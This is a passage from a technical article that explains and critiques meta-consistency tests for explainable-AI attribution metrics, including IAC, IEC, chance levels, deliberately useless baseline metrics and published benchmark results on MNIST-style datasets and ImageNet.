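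The value itself also varies by chance. The average of five independent, evenly spread p-values has a standard deviation of 0.13, so it would usually fall between 0.25 and 0.75. In practice the spread can be wider, because all K runs share one set of original scores, and an unusual random draw in computing those scores affects every comparison. Scoring the unperturbed images again for each run would remove this dependence but require more computation.

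### Reversing the value for damage

Under damaging perturbations, the scores should change, so a low p-value is better. Hedström and colleagues therefore report 1 − IAC, so that higher is again better. If all six images in the example lose quality in every run, each p-value is 0.031 and 1 − IAC is 0.969. This is the highest value possible with six images, though larger samples can come closer to 1.

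After the reversal, 0.5 means something different, because a damage IAC of 0.5 is what a tester would see if the metric had not responded to the damage at all. A metric that ignores the model and whose scores vary at random has p-values that average 0.5, and 1 − 0.5 is also 0.5.

The two versions are also linked. If a metric responds to damage exactly as it responds to harmless noise, its average p-value is the same in both cases, so its two reported values add up to 1. Such a metric might score 0.1 for noise and 0.9 for damage. It moves just as consistently in both cases, although the 0.9 alone looks like a strong reaction to damage, so it makes sense to read the two values together.

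The reversed value also does not show whether the scores got worse. The test is two-sided, so six scores that all improve after the model breaks still give 0.969. In the weight test on ImageNet, Max-Sensitivity had a perfect damage IAC of 1.00 even though only about 2% of its scores got worse.

Conversely, a metric can react strongly but appear not to have reacted if its scores don't move in a common direction. In the three-feature example, one damaged input raised the entropy and another lowered it. If a test set contains both kinds of input in balance, the changes cancel in the rank sums.

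### Comparing rankings under harmless noise

People mostly use these metrics to choose between attribution methods, so whether the order holds matters more to them than whether the scores do. IEC covers this. Hedström and colleagues first average each score over the K runs, and then calculate

IEC = (1/(N × L)) Σᵢ Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ

where L is the number of attribution methods and Uᵢⱼ is 1 if method j passed on image i and 0 if it didn't. Under harmless noise, a method passes if it has the same rank before and after.

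Their example has three methods with scores of 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66 on one image. If higher is better, the ranks are 2, 1 and 3. Suppose the averaged scores after harmless noise are 0.81, 0.80 and 0.66. The ranks are now 1, 2 and 3, so only the third method has kept its rank.

On a second image the scores go from 0.90, 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.88, 0.52 and 0.31. The ranks are 1, 2 and 3 both times, so all three methods pass. Four of the six entries in U are 1, so IEC is 4/6 = 0.67.

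Unlike IAC, this value doesn't fall just because the tester adds images. A uniform shift of 0.001 doesn't affect it either, since all the methods move together. But it does fall when nearly tied methods swap places. In the first image, two methods with almost the same score after the noise swapped places, which removed two of the three points.

A change in one method's rank can change the ranks of all the others. If the metric ranks six methods and the last one moves to first place, the other five each drop by one. No method keeps its old rank, so the image contributes 0, even though the other five are still in the same order.

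Exact ties also complicate the comparison, because several methods will often share a score under the Pointing-Game and the formula doesn't define how to rank them. Code that breaks ties by column order will return the same ranking before and after the perturbation, so the metric gets a perfect score for a ranking that came from the column order. A tester should count the ties before trusting a high value.

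### What averaging first can hide

IAC tests each of the K runs separately and averages the results. IEC averages the scores first and then makes one comparison, which can make a metric look steadier than it would in a single use.

Suppose the first method's original score is 0.76 and the second's is 0.86. Over five runs, the first method scores 0.96, 0.56, 0.96, 0.56 and 0.76, while the second stays at 0.86. The first method outscores the second in two of the five runs, but its average is still 0.76, so IEC records no change.

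A larger K strengthens this effect by smoothing out more of the noise, so IEC values with different K aren't quite comparable. A tester interested in single runs should calculate the rank agreement for each run and then average the results.

### The chance level for rankings

A metric that ranks attribution methods at random still gets some ranks right. With three methods, it gets one third of the ranks right on average. Of the six possible orders, one matches the original in all three places, three match in one place, and two match in none, which gives 6 matches out of 18.

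A random reordering of L methods leaves one of them in its old place on average, so the proportion that keep their place by chance averages 1/L. Hedström and colleagues give this figure in a footnote, and their random metric scored 0.248, close to the 0.25 they expected.

They ranked three methods on ImageNet and six on the other datasets, so chance is 0.33 on ImageNet and 0.17 on the others. Their comparison of network architectures used only two methods, so chance there is 0.5. Faithfulness Correlation's values of 0.34 on ImageNet and 0.19 on MNIST are both barely above chance, even though they look quite different.

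A simple correction puts the results on one scale:

corrected IEC = (IEC − 1/L) / (1 − 1/L)

This gives 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The 0.67 from the worked example becomes 0.5, because it lies halfway between chance and a perfect score. With six methods, the same 0.67 would become 0.6.

### Comparing scores under damage

Harmless perturbations should leave the rankings unchanged, but Hedström and colleagues reject the opposite requirement, that damaging ones change them, because damage can lower every method's score by the same amount. If scores of 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66 fall to 0.46, 0.56 and 0.36, the metric has reacted as it should, but the ranks are still 2, 1 and 3. Nobody can rule out such an even fall in advance, because there is no way to verify how the attribution methods themselves respond to a broken model.

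Under damage, they instead set Uᵢⱼ to 1 if method j's averaged score on image i is worse than its own original score. In the example all three scores fell, so the image gets 3 out of 3. If the damaged scores were 0.51, 0.90 and 0.40, the second method's score would have improved and the image would get 2 out of 3. Despite its name, inter-consistency under damage does not compare attribution methods with each other.

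The rule assumes that the original score is close to the best the method can achieve on that image, so that damage can only lower it. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that real scores vary too much for this to always hold, and they don't expect values near 1 in practice.

Some metrics can't reach a value of 1. If the Pointing-Game gives an intact map 0, the damaged map can't score lower, so a metric with hits on 60% of the intact maps can reach at most 0.60. A tester should report that ceiling next to the result.

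The chance level is also different here. If a metric's scores scatter symmetrically and independently of the model, the new score is worse than the old one about half the time, regardless of the number of attribution methods. A metric whose scores never change gets 0, because an equal score doesn't count as worse. A metric that outputs noise therefore gets a higher value than one that never changes, and a value of 0.5 isn't evidence that a metric reacts to the perturbation.

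Counting how often scores get worse in the harmless runs gives a baseline for the damaging ones. If 55% of scores get worse under damage and 54% do under harmless noise, the metric is hardly responding to the damage. The tester already has both sets of scores, so the comparison needs no new maps.

Some metrics, such as entropy and Max-Sensitivity, give lower scores to better explanations. The tester declares the direction for each metric in the software's "score_direction" setting. If this setting is wrong and there are no ties, a metric whose scores get worse in 90% of cases is reported as 0.10 instead of 0.90. A damage value far below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the setting before concluding that the metric is at fault.

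### Measures of size and of rank correlation

Most of the trouble with IAC comes from using a p-value, which depends on the size of the sample as well as the size of the effect. An effect size removes the dependence on sample size. The simplest one for the signed-rank test is the larger rank sum minus the smaller, divided by their total, which gives (15 − 6)/21 = 0.43 for the six images in the table. For the shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, IAC fell from 0.43 to 0.03 as the sample grew, whereas this measure settles at about 0.11.

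It still ignores how far the scores moved, so a shift of 0.001 on all six images gets the maximum of 1. To account for size, a tester can divide the typical change in score by the typical gap between attribution methods' scores. Suppose that gap is about 0.10. The shift of 0.001 is then 1% of the gap, while the scattered changes in the table, with a median size of 0.035, are 35% of it. The scattered changes are more likely to change a ranking, but IAC is 0.44 for them and 0.03 for the tiny shift. The drawback of using the gap is that somebody has to decide what percentage is acceptable.

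Rank correlations are the obvious replacement for the exact matching in IEC. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of attribution methods whose order held minus the share whose order flipped. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is the chance level for any number of methods. When the last of six methods jumps to first place, 5 of the 15 pairs flip and tau is 0.33, whereas the image's contribution to IEC is 0. Kendall's W measures agreement among many rankings at once and equals 1 when they all agree. In the example where the winner changed in two runs out of five and the third method always came last, W is 0.76, which reflects the instability that averaging first had hidden.

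Tau still treats a swap between two methods with nearly equal scores the same as a swap between two methods that are far apart. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) addresses this problem for metrics that score machine translations with a measure called Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). PDP takes the difference in score between every two translations of the same text, pools these differences over all texts, and correlates the metric's differences with those of human raters. It gives large differences more weight and never directly compares scores for different texts.

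The same idea works with images in place of texts, attribution methods in place of translation systems, and the metric's own scores before the noise in place of human ratings. In the ranking example, the score differences between pairs of methods before the noise are −0.10, 0.10 and 0.20 on the first image and 0.40, 0.60 and 0.20 on the second. After the noise, they are 0.01, 0.15 and 0.14 on the first image and 0.36, 0.57 and 0.21 on the second. PDP includes each difference with both signs so that the order of the methods doesn't matter, and the correlation is 0.98. IEC was 0.67 for the same data because a swap between two methods with close scores counted in full.

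Dilanni and Deutsch tested PDP with a deliberately handicapped metric that scored translations without the source text or a reference. Such a metric should rank low. PDP ranked it 16th out of 26, while a measure derived from Kendall's tau ranked it 6th.

They also added noise to human scores and expressed each measure's loss as a share of the loss that random scores would cause, so 0 means no loss and 1 means no better than guessing. For IEC, this share equals 1 minus the corrected value given above. PDP held up well against random noise across all the scores, but a single extreme outlier hurt it more than it hurt the tau-based measure.

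That weakness could matter for explanation metrics such as the Local Lipschitz Estimate, which has no upper limit, so one image can produce an enormous score. A rank-based measure is safer there. Dilanni and Deutsch tested PDP only on translation, where human ratings provide an outside standard. A perturbation test instead compares a metric's scores with its own earlier scores, so a high correlation shows only that the metric is self-consistent.

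PDP handles a useless metric better than IEC does when the metric gives every candidate the same score. The correlation is then undefined, and Dilanni and Deutsch set it to 0, whereas IEC can be perfect under harmless noise if the code breaks ties by column order. Hedström and colleagues built a different kind of constant metric, which assigns varied scores once, at random, and repeats them whatever happens to the model. Its scores before and after are identical, so PDP would be 1, and only a damage test can show that the metric is useless.

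### Reading the four values

Each of the four values needs to be compared with its own reference points before they are combined into one score. Hedström and colleagues state the 1/L chance level and report the results for a constant metric. The other chance levels follow from their formulas if a metric's scores scatter symmetrically and don't depend on the model.

| Value | At its best | At chance | Constant metric |
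|---|---|---|---|
| IAC, harmless noise | 1 if scores don't move; about 0.5 if they scatter without a real shift | About 0.5 | 1 |
| IAC, damage (reversed) | Close to 1 | About 0.5 | 0 |
| IEC, harmless noise | 1 | 1/L: 0.33 with three methods, 0.17 with six | 1 |
| IEC, damage | 1, or lower if some original scores can't get worse | About 0.5 | 0 |

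## Combining the results and testing the procedure itself

Hedström and colleagues combine the four values into one score, meta-consistency (MC), which is their plain average:

MC = (IAC harmless + IAC damage + IEC harmless + IEC damage) / 4

MC is the average of the four scores, using the reversed form of the IAC for damage, and ranges from 0 to 1. For example, Pixel-Flipping scored 0.518, 0.691, 0.707 and 0.574 with noise added to ImageNet images, which gives an MC of 0.62. With noise added to the network's weights, its MC was 0.77. Averaging the two results gives an overall MC of 0.70.

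A single number makes metrics easy to compare and can serve as a target for tuning a metric's settings. But a score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what score a useless metric would get.

### Two metrics built to fail

Hedström and colleagues provide that comparison with two deliberately bad metrics, which they built to check their procedure. Neither uses the model, the image or the attribution map.

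The first is the constant metric, which returns the same random set of scores after every perturbation. Its four values are 1, 0, 1 and 0 on both the input test and the weight test.

The second metric draws new scores every time, from different distributions before and after the perturbation. The mean is between −100,000 and −1 before and between 0 and 1 after, so the scores rise after any perturbation, however slight. On the input test, the metric got 0.015, 0.983, 0.248 and 0, and the weight test gave nearly the same values.

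The first two values show that the scores shifted under both harmless noise and damage. The third is at the chance level for four attribution methods. The fourth is 0 because the new scores are always higher, and higher scores count as better in this test.

All of this matches what Hedström and colleagues expected, so the code appears to work as intended. They ran the check five times. Their text gives K as 10, the table's caption gives it as 5, and the sample command on PyPI uses 3. The discrepancy shouldn't matter much to anyone repeating the check, because K mainly affects how much the values vary between runs.

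The paper lists the four values for the bad metrics without averaging them. The averages are 0.50 for the constant metric and 0.31 for the random one. A metric that ignores its input can therefore reach 0.50, so an MC near 0.5 is not evidence that a metric partly works.

Other random metrics could get a different MC. This one gets 0.31 only because its scores happen to rise after the perturbation. If the two distributions were swapped, the scores would always fall, the fourth value would be 1, and MC would be 0.56. A metric whose scores scatter around the same average before and after would get the chance level on each value, for an MC of 0.44 with four attribution methods.

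| Useless metric | IAC, harmless | IAC, damage | IEC, harmless | IEC, damage | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (published) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.50 |
| Random, scores rise (published, input test) | 0.015 | 0.983 | 0.248 | 0.000 | 0.31 |
| Random, scores fall (calculated) | 0.015 | 0.983 | 0.248 | 1.000 | 0.56 |
| Random, no shift (calculated) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

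### Why a tester needs both perturbations

If a tester used only harmless noise, the constant metric would look perfect. The random metric would get 0.983 for IAC if the tester used only damaging perturbations, and although its IEC of 0 reveals the flaw, this is only because of the direction its scores jump. The version whose scores fall would look almost perfect on both IAC and IEC under damage, so a tester would need harmless noise to detect it.

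The same problem arises when researchers test explanations instead of metrics. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* applies only mild changes, and an explanation method that returns the same map for every input gets the top stability score of 1. A linear model trained on the features this method ranked highest had no predictive value (R² of about 0), while one trained on the top features from Input×Gradient had an R² of 0.87. Yet Input×Gradient scored 0.21 for stability over time. The paper proposes combining its stability index with a requirement that the explanation be non-trivial or useful. This requirement plays much the same role as the damage test.

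Hedström and colleagues conclude that if a metric's scores are unrelated to the model, the data or the explanations, at least one of the two kinds of perturbation will reveal it. This is true of their two metrics but less clear for the random metric with no shift. None of that metric's values is near 0, so it looks mediocre rather than broken. A tester would have to compare each value with its chance level to see that the metric is useless.

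A metric that ignores only the explanation would be harder to detect. Suppose it returns the model's probability for the originally predicted class, plus a small fixed bonus for each attribution method: 0.03 for Gradient, 0.02 for GradCAM and 0.01 for Occlusion. Harmless noise barely changes the probability, and the ranking of the methods never changes. Damage changes the predicted class, so the probability of the original class nearly always falls. The four values would be roughly 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, giving an MC of about 0.88. The best overall MC for any of the ten real metrics in the 2023 benchmark was 0.74.

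This example is a calculation, not an experiment. The tests check whether a score follows the state of the model, and a score can do that without depending on the attribution map.

### What the average hides

In the weight test, the Pointing-Game behaved like the constant metric, getting exactly 1, 0, 1 and 0 on both MNIST and fMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Its scores did not change at all when the weights were damaged, even though its MC of 0.500 looks like a middling result.

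Entropy also had an MC of 0.500 in both of those tests, but from different values (0.167, 0.833, 1.000 and 0.000). Its two IAC values add up to 1, as they do when a metric reacts to damage exactly as it reacts to harmless noise, so the 0.833 need not mean a strong reaction to damage. Any two IAC values that add up to 1 contribute a total of 0.25 to MC. If the metric also keeps the attribution methods in a fixed order, the harmless IEC adds another 0.25, so the metric gets at least 0.50 without telling damage from harmless noise.

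Two metrics can also have nearly the same MC for quite different reasons. These are the results of the two robustness metrics in the weight test on ImageNet:

| Metric | IAC, harmless | IAC, damage | IEC, harmless | IEC, damage | MC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.023 | 0.600 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.498 | 0.485 | 0.895 | 0.498 | 0.594 |

Max-Sensitivity's scores nearly always moved in the wrong direction, while the Local Lipschitz Estimate was at about the chance level on both damage values. Neither metric detected the damage properly, but someone choosing between them would want to know that Max-Sensitivity's scores were misleading and the Local Lipschitz Estimate's were uninformative. They couldn't learn this from the difference of 0.006 in MC.

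Averaging the input test and the weight test can hide just as much. On the digits with photographic backgrounds, the Pointing-Game had an MC of 0.873 on the input test, one of the best results in the benchmark. On the weight test it had 0.502, the average of 0.995, 0.013, 0.999 and 0.001. The overall score of 0.69 hides the difference between the two tests. The weight test result matters more for finding out whether explanations depend on what the network learned.

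### Changing the attribution methods

MC also depends on which attribution methods the metric scores. To measure this effect, Hedström and colleagues recomputed MC with sets of two, three and four methods on MNIST, fMNIST and the digits on photographic backgrounds, using K = 5 and three runs. The pairs included Gradient with Input×Gradient, and Gradient with Occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. One set of four was Gradient, Saliency, Occlusion and GradCAM.

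They then compared the two metrics in each category, using error bars to show how much each one's MC varied. They found that the bars generally didn't overlap and concluded that the choice of methods has limited influence. This is good evidence that the better metric of a pair usually stays better, but not that the value of MC stays the same. The experiment didn't include ImageNet.

The finding is consistent with the chance level of the harmless IEC, which falls from 0.50 with two methods to 0.25 with four. The harmless IEC is only one of the four values in MC, so this lowers MC by just 0.06, and only if the metric ranks the methods at random. A metric with a stable ranking has an IEC near 1 for any number of methods, so its MC hardly changes.

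Still, 0.06 is larger than some of the differences people would use to choose a metric. On MNIST, the overall MC was 0.558 for Sparseness and 0.521 for entropy, a gap of 0.04. The number of methods also affects comparisons between datasets. For Faithfulness Correlation, whose rankings are close to chance on both ImageNet and MNIST, the difference in harmless IEC between the two datasets changes MC by 0.04. Using the chance-corrected IEC in the average would remove nearly all of that change.

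The correction doesn't help when two attribution methods produce almost the same map, because their nearly tied scores can still swap ranks. A tester should therefore keep the set of methods fixed when comparing metrics, and name the methods when reporting an MC.

### Alternatives to a plain average

The simplest alternative is to report all four values for each test, as Hedström and colleagues do in their tables. They also draw the values as area graphs, where a larger coloured area means a better metric. The area is no more reliable than the average, because on an ordinary four-axis chart it depends on the order of the axes. The constant metric's values would enclose no area if the harmless and damage axes alternated, but a quarter of the maximum area if the two harmless axes were next to each other.

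In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) show why the separate values matter. They changed Pixel-Flipping to subtract the score of a map with its ranking reversed. On fMNIST this gave an MC of 0.801, compared with 0.579 when they subtracted the score of a random map. From the MC alone, a reader couldn't tell whether the metric had become steadier or more responsive to damage. Eiras-Franco and colleagues report that the improvement was clearest in the IEC for damage, and they give the four values in area graphs. The MC rose by 0.222, so the four values rose by 0.89 in total. The damage IEC could have accounted for all of that only if it had started at 0.11 or below.

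*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) proposes a standard template for reporting new metrics. The template includes a summary of how sensitive and stable the metric is, along with its assumptions and the models and data behind the results. These four values would fit under its heading for validation evidence, though the template doesn't require them.

Another option is to require a minimum score on every test. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) did this in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* for a different kind of explanation, a short text describing what makes a single neuron respond. A good metric should give a lower score when the description is too narrow or too broad. They imitated these faults by removing half of the labels marking where a concept occurs, or by adding random labels until there were twice as many. A metric passed only if its score fell for more than 90% of neurons in every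 test, and 5 of the 18 metrics passed.

Averaging the results of the two tests would hide how differently recall did on them. Recall is the share of a neuron's most strongly activating inputs that fit the description. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, its score fell for 98.66% of neurons when labels were missing and for 0% when there were extra labels. If a neuron responds only to pets, "animal" gets the same perfect recall as "pet", because every pet is an animal. Recall's average across the two tests is 49%, close to the 47% for accuracy, which did poorly on both. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a metric to be reliable.

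Each of the four values in MC needs its own minimum. A single minimum of 90% could reject a sound metric, because its harmless IAC can be about 0.5 and its damage IEC well below 1. One possible set is 0.25 for the harmless IAC, 0.9 for the damage IAC, 0.5 for the chance-corrected IEC and 0.7 for the damage IEC. These numbers are a judgement based on the chance levels and have no published support. The two IAC minimums would also need adjusting for the number of images.

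With these minimums, the Local Lipschitz Estimate is the only one of the ten metrics that passes both the input test and the weight test on MNIST. But it is also one of the metrics that did not distinguish the reversed attribution method from the correct one in the four-pixel example.

A third option is to multiply the four values. Hedström and colleagues don't propose or test this option, which is inferred from the arithmetic. Taking the fourth root of the product (the geometric mean) keeps the result on a similar scale to MC. Both of the published bad metrics get 0 because each has at least one value of 0. In the ImageNet weight test, Max-Sensitivity drops from 0.60 to 0.31, while the Local Lipschitz Estimate only drops from 0.59 to 0.57.

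But multiplication lets the least reliable value strongly affect the result. The harmless IAC can be close to 0 merely because the sample is large, and the product would then be close to 0 even for a metric whose rankings are perfectly stable. The product also doesn't identify every bad metric, since a random metric with no shift and four attribution methods still gets 0.42. The probability metric that ignores the explanation gets 0.84 and would also pass all four minimums.

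## What the tests show about common metrics

Hedström and colleagues ran the input test and the weight test on all ten metrics from the four-pixel example. They trained small networks to classify MNIST, fMNIST and cMNIST, which puts the digits on photographic backgrounds, and used a ready-made ResNet-18 for ImageNet. On the small datasets, they used each metric to score six attribution methods: Gradient, Saliency, GradCAM, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and GradientSHAP, which averages slopes at randomly chosen points between a reference image and the input. On ImageNet, they used each metric to score three methods.

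These are the 2023 results for overall MC, the average of the two tests:

| Metric | Family | MNIST | fMNIST | cMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | Faithfulness | 0.540 | 0.530 | 0.562 |
| Pixel-Flipping | Faithfulness | 0.626 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
| Max-Sensitivity | Robustness | 0.649 | 0.639 | 0.637 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | Robustness | 0.741 | 0.710 | 0.697 |
| Pointing-Game | Localisation | 0.586 | 0.583 | 0.687 |
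| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Localisation | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.621 |
| Sparseness | Complexity | 0.558 | 0.536 | 0.616 |
| Complexity (entropy) | Complexity | 0.521 | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation | Randomisation | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.657 |
| Random Logit | Randomisation | 0.666 | 0.689 | 0.713 |

(The paper prints 0.530 for Pixel-Flipping on fMNIST. This looks like a misprint, because the metric's two test results average 0.611.)

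No metric scored close to 1. All thirty averages were above the constant metric's 0.50, but half were above it by less than 0.11. On ImageNet, Faithfulness Correlation scored 0.480, below the constant metric.

Within each family, the same metric ranked first on all three small datasets. But when Hedström and colleagues counted only leads of at least two standard deviations, the top metric varied more in the localisation and randomisation families.

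### Telling the two tests apart

The published tables give each metric two rows, distinguished only by shading, with grey for the input test and white for the weight test. The rows are easy to mix up, and some metrics behave very differently in the two tests.

The lower row of each pair appears to be the input test, because Hedström and colleagues write that localisation metrics failed to react to damaged inputs, and the values near zero are in the lower rows.

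The other piece of evidence comes from the formulas of the two robustness metrics. Both start from the same change in the map, which Max-Sensitivity divides by the size of the image and the Local Lipschitz Estimate by the size of the noise it adds. Scrambling the weights affects neither divisor, so in the weight test the two metrics should get worse together, as they do in the upper rows. On MNIST, Max-Sensitivity got worse in 73% of cases and the Local Lipschitz Estimate in 75%, and on the other two small datasets the two shares differ by a percentage point or less. In the lower rows for MNIST, the shares are 1% and 79%, a gap too large to make sense unless the image itself changed.

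Several results quoted earlier are therefore attributed to the wrong test. The Pointing-Game's values of 1, 0, 1 and 0, entropy's MC of 0.500 and the ImageNet comparison of the two robustness metrics come from the input test. Entropy's IAC of 0.009 and the Pointing-Game's MC of 0.873 come from the weight test. If the ImageNet table keeps the same order, Pixel-Flipping's 0.62 also comes from the weight test and its 0.77 from the input test.

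### Rankings that harmless noise reshuffles

Faithfulness Correlation showed the clearest overreaction to harmless noise. It kept 19% of ranks on MNIST and 33% to 34% on ImageNet, close to chance in both tests.

Under harmless noise, the metric's scores moved in no common direction, and its IAC was about 0.5 on all three small datasets, the value for random scatter. Much of the scatter probably comes from the metric itself, because it picks random groups of pixels and, in this benchmark, filled them with random values instead of a fixed colour. If so, the rankings would be almost as unstable without the noise.

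Pixel-Flipping used the same random fill but chose pixels in the order set by the map rather than at random. It kept between 29% and 33% of its ranks on the small datasets, or 0.14 to 0.20 after correcting for chance. On ImageNet, with only three methods to rank, it kept 70.7%, or 0.56 after correction. The difference between the two faithfulness metrics is therefore large on ImageNet and modest elsewhere.

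Hedström and colleagues connect these results with earlier studies in which changing the fill value changed faithfulness metrics' rankings. They still advise against dropping these metrics, because they measure how the map relates to the model, which a simple measure of concentration can't do. This seems right, although the rankings from this family, the one people most need, are also the least steady.

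Faithfulness Correlation reacts to damage, though weakly, so an MC below 0.50 doesn't make it worse than a constant metric for every purpose. Its scores got worse in 58% to 63% of cases on MNIST and cMNIST, while a constant metric's scores never get worse. On fMNIST the share was only 50% to 52%, even though the damage IAC in the input test was 0.994. Both results are possible if damage clearly shifted each attribution method's scores, but upward for some methods and downward for others, so that the shifts cancelled out.

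### Scores that shift while the ranking holds

As on MNIST, Entropy's scores overreacted to harmless weight noise on the other two small datasets, but its ranking held. Its IAC was 0.050 on fMNIST and 0.056 on cMNIST, and it kept at least 99.6% of its ranks on both.

The shift matters mainly to someone who applies a fixed cut-off, such as rejecting every map with an entropy above 5.

The near-perfect ranking doesn't prove precision either, because attribution methods differ greatly in how widely they spread credit. GradCAM, for example, produces broad, smooth patches, while Integrated Gradients gives no credit to pixels that match its reference image. With differences this large, even a crude measure of concentration would rank the methods in the same order each time.

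Random Logit shows the same pattern in a milder form. Its IAC under harmless noise was as low as 0.062 on fMNIST, but it kept between 86% and 96% of its ranks on the small datasets.

### Localisation metrics and the size of the mask

In the input test on MNIST and fMNIST, the Pointing-Game's results were identical to those of a constant metric. Hedström and colleagues found this counterintuitive, because damaged inputs usually scatter the attributions, which should move the highest one off the object. They suggest that the mask is the cause, since almost any map will get a high score if the mask is large enough.

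In the three-feature example, the map is (2.0, 0.5, −0.2) for the original input and (0.2, 0.3, −0.9) for the damaged one, so the highest attribution moves from a to b. If the mask holds only a, the Pointing-Game falls from 1 to 0. If it holds both a and b, the score stays at 1, although the map has changed almost completely. (This uses signed values, as the benchmark did. With absolute values, c would rank first after the damage and the score would fall to 0 with either mask.)

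The masks in the benchmark are boxes drawn around the object. They cover 25% of the image on cMNIST and about 35% on MNIST and fMNIST, though some cover as much as 64%. In the weight test, the localisation metrics did react more strongly on the dataset with the smallest boxes:

| Share of scores that got worse, weight test | MNIST | fMNIST | cMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing-Game | 0.108 | 0.084 | 0.527 |
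| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.553 | 0.460 | 0.791 |

The difference between a box covering 25% of the image and one covering 35% seems too small to account for the better results on cMNIST, which Hedström and colleagues take as support for their explanation. The damage IEC averages five noisy runs before comparing, so a hit on the intact image counts as worse if even one of the five runs misses. If damage moved the highest attribution to a random pixel in each run, all five would land inside a 35% box only about 0.5% of the time, so nearly every hit should have counted as worse.

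Another possible explanation is the background. MNIST digits sit on plain black, and Integrated Gradients and Occlusion usually represent a missing pixel as black. If they do, a black background gets no attribution no matter how badly the network is scrambled, so the highest attribution must fall on or near the digit, inside the box. On cMNIST the background is a photograph, so the highest attribution can be anywhere in the image. The published experiments change the background, the network and the size of the box together, so they can't separate these causes. Enlarging the box while keeping the images and the network fixed would isolate the effect of box size.

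### A possible fault in the input test

In the input test on cMNIST, the Pointing-Game behaved almost exactly like a constant metric. Mask size can't explain this result, because the boxes cover only a quarter of the image.

Other metrics, including two that use no mask, are similarly unresponsive. The next table gives the average p-values from the input test, before the reversal for damage. A metric that detects damage should have a much lower value in the damage column than in the harmless one.

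| Metric | MNIST, harmless | MNIST, damage | fMNIST, harmless | fMNIST, damage | cMNIST, harmless | cMNIST, damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing-Game | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.940 | 0.929 | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.640 | 0.694 |
| Sparseness | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.917 | 0.930 | 0.626 | 0.687 |
| Entropy | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.062 | 0.072 |
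| Pixel-Flipping | 0.485 | 0.000 | 0.453 | 0.000 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.519 | 0.026 | 0.567 | 0.104 | 0.508 | 0.001 |

The top four metrics are computed from the map, and the localisation metrics among them also use a mask. All four responded to heavy noise almost exactly as they did to harmless noise. Pixel-Flipping and the Local Lipschitz Estimate, which also run the model on the noisy image, reacted clearly to heavy noise.

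This pattern suggests that the maps hardly changed, as does the damage IEC for Sparseness, which was 0.084 on MNIST and 0.083 on fMNIST. Both values are very close to one twelfth, the expected result if five of the six attribution methods returned the same maps as before and the sixth, GradientSHAP, varied at random and so got worse half the time.

Noise strong enough to change a prediction should alter the maps of all six methods. The software may have given these metrics the maps of the original images instead of new maps for the noisy ones. The published figures aren't enough to confirm this, and entropy's value of 0.167 fits this explanation less well, since unchanged maps should produce high p-values. Anyone repeating the benchmark can check by comparing a few maps from before and after the noise is added.

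For now, the input-test results for these four metrics are weak evidence against the metrics themselves. This affects how the metric families compare. Averaged over both tests and the three small datasets, localisation metrics have an MC of 0.59, and complexity metrics come last with 0.55. In the weight test alone, localisation rises to 0.69, just behind robustness at 0.71, and faithfulness comes last with 0.57.

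Hedström and colleagues advise against relying too heavily on localisation metrics. This is good advice for large masks, whatever caused the benchmark result.

### Reactions in the wrong direction

In the input test on ImageNet, Max-Sensitivity's scores shifted consistently under damage but got worse in only 2.3% of cases.

Hedström and colleagues state that they reverse the comparison for robustness metrics, so a wrong direction setting probably didn't produce this result. The weight test supports this, because Max-Sensitivity and the Local Lipschitz Estimate got worse about equally often in it. They wouldn't have if the software had treated them in opposite ways.

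The more likely cause is that Max-Sensitivity's formula divides by the size of the image, measured as the length of its pixel vector. The damaging noise brightens an image, which usually increases this length. For a typical MNIST digit, adding noise between 0 and 1 increases it from about 9 to about 21, so the change in the map would have to more than double before the score got worse.

Suppose that damage increases the length of an image from 2 to 4, and that the largest change in its explanation map rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The explanation has become less stable, but Max-Sensitivity falls from 0.25 to 0.20, which would normally indicate an improvement, because it divides the change by the image's length. The Local Lipschitz Estimate divides the change by the size of the probing noise, here 0.1, so it correctly rises from 5 to 8.

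The benchmark's figures also leave unclear whether some metrics are scored in the right direction. In the weight test on MNIST, entropy got worse in only 16% of cases, so by this measure damage usually made the maps more concentrated. Sparseness, computed from the same maps, got worse in 57%. The two formulas can disagree about individual maps, but they measure much the same thing, so a gap this wide is a reason to check whether the software counts higher or lower entropy as better.

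Pixel-Flipping's published damage IEC in the input test was unexpectedly high, at about 0.80 on MNIST and 0.82 on fMNIST. If damage lowers the model's score for the original class, the curve starts lower and the area under it should shrink, which counts as an improvement. In the four-pixel example, blacking out pixels one and two reduces the area from 9.5 to 0.5. Either the noisy images kept unexpectedly high scores as the pixels were flipped, or the software treated a large area as good. If the software did, the correct values would be about 0.20 and 0.18, and the metric would belong with Max-Sensitivity.

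Under damaging perturbations, the Model Parameter Randomisation score got worse in fewer than half the cases on fMNIST and cMNIST. But it is doubtful that damage should worsen this score. The metric compares maps from the network with maps from a randomised copy, and there is no obvious reason why scrambling the network first would make the two sets of maps more alike.

### Why robustness and randomisation metrics scored highest

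Across the three small datasets, robustness metrics averaged 0.68 and randomisation metrics 0.65. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the randomness built into both kinds of metric may help.

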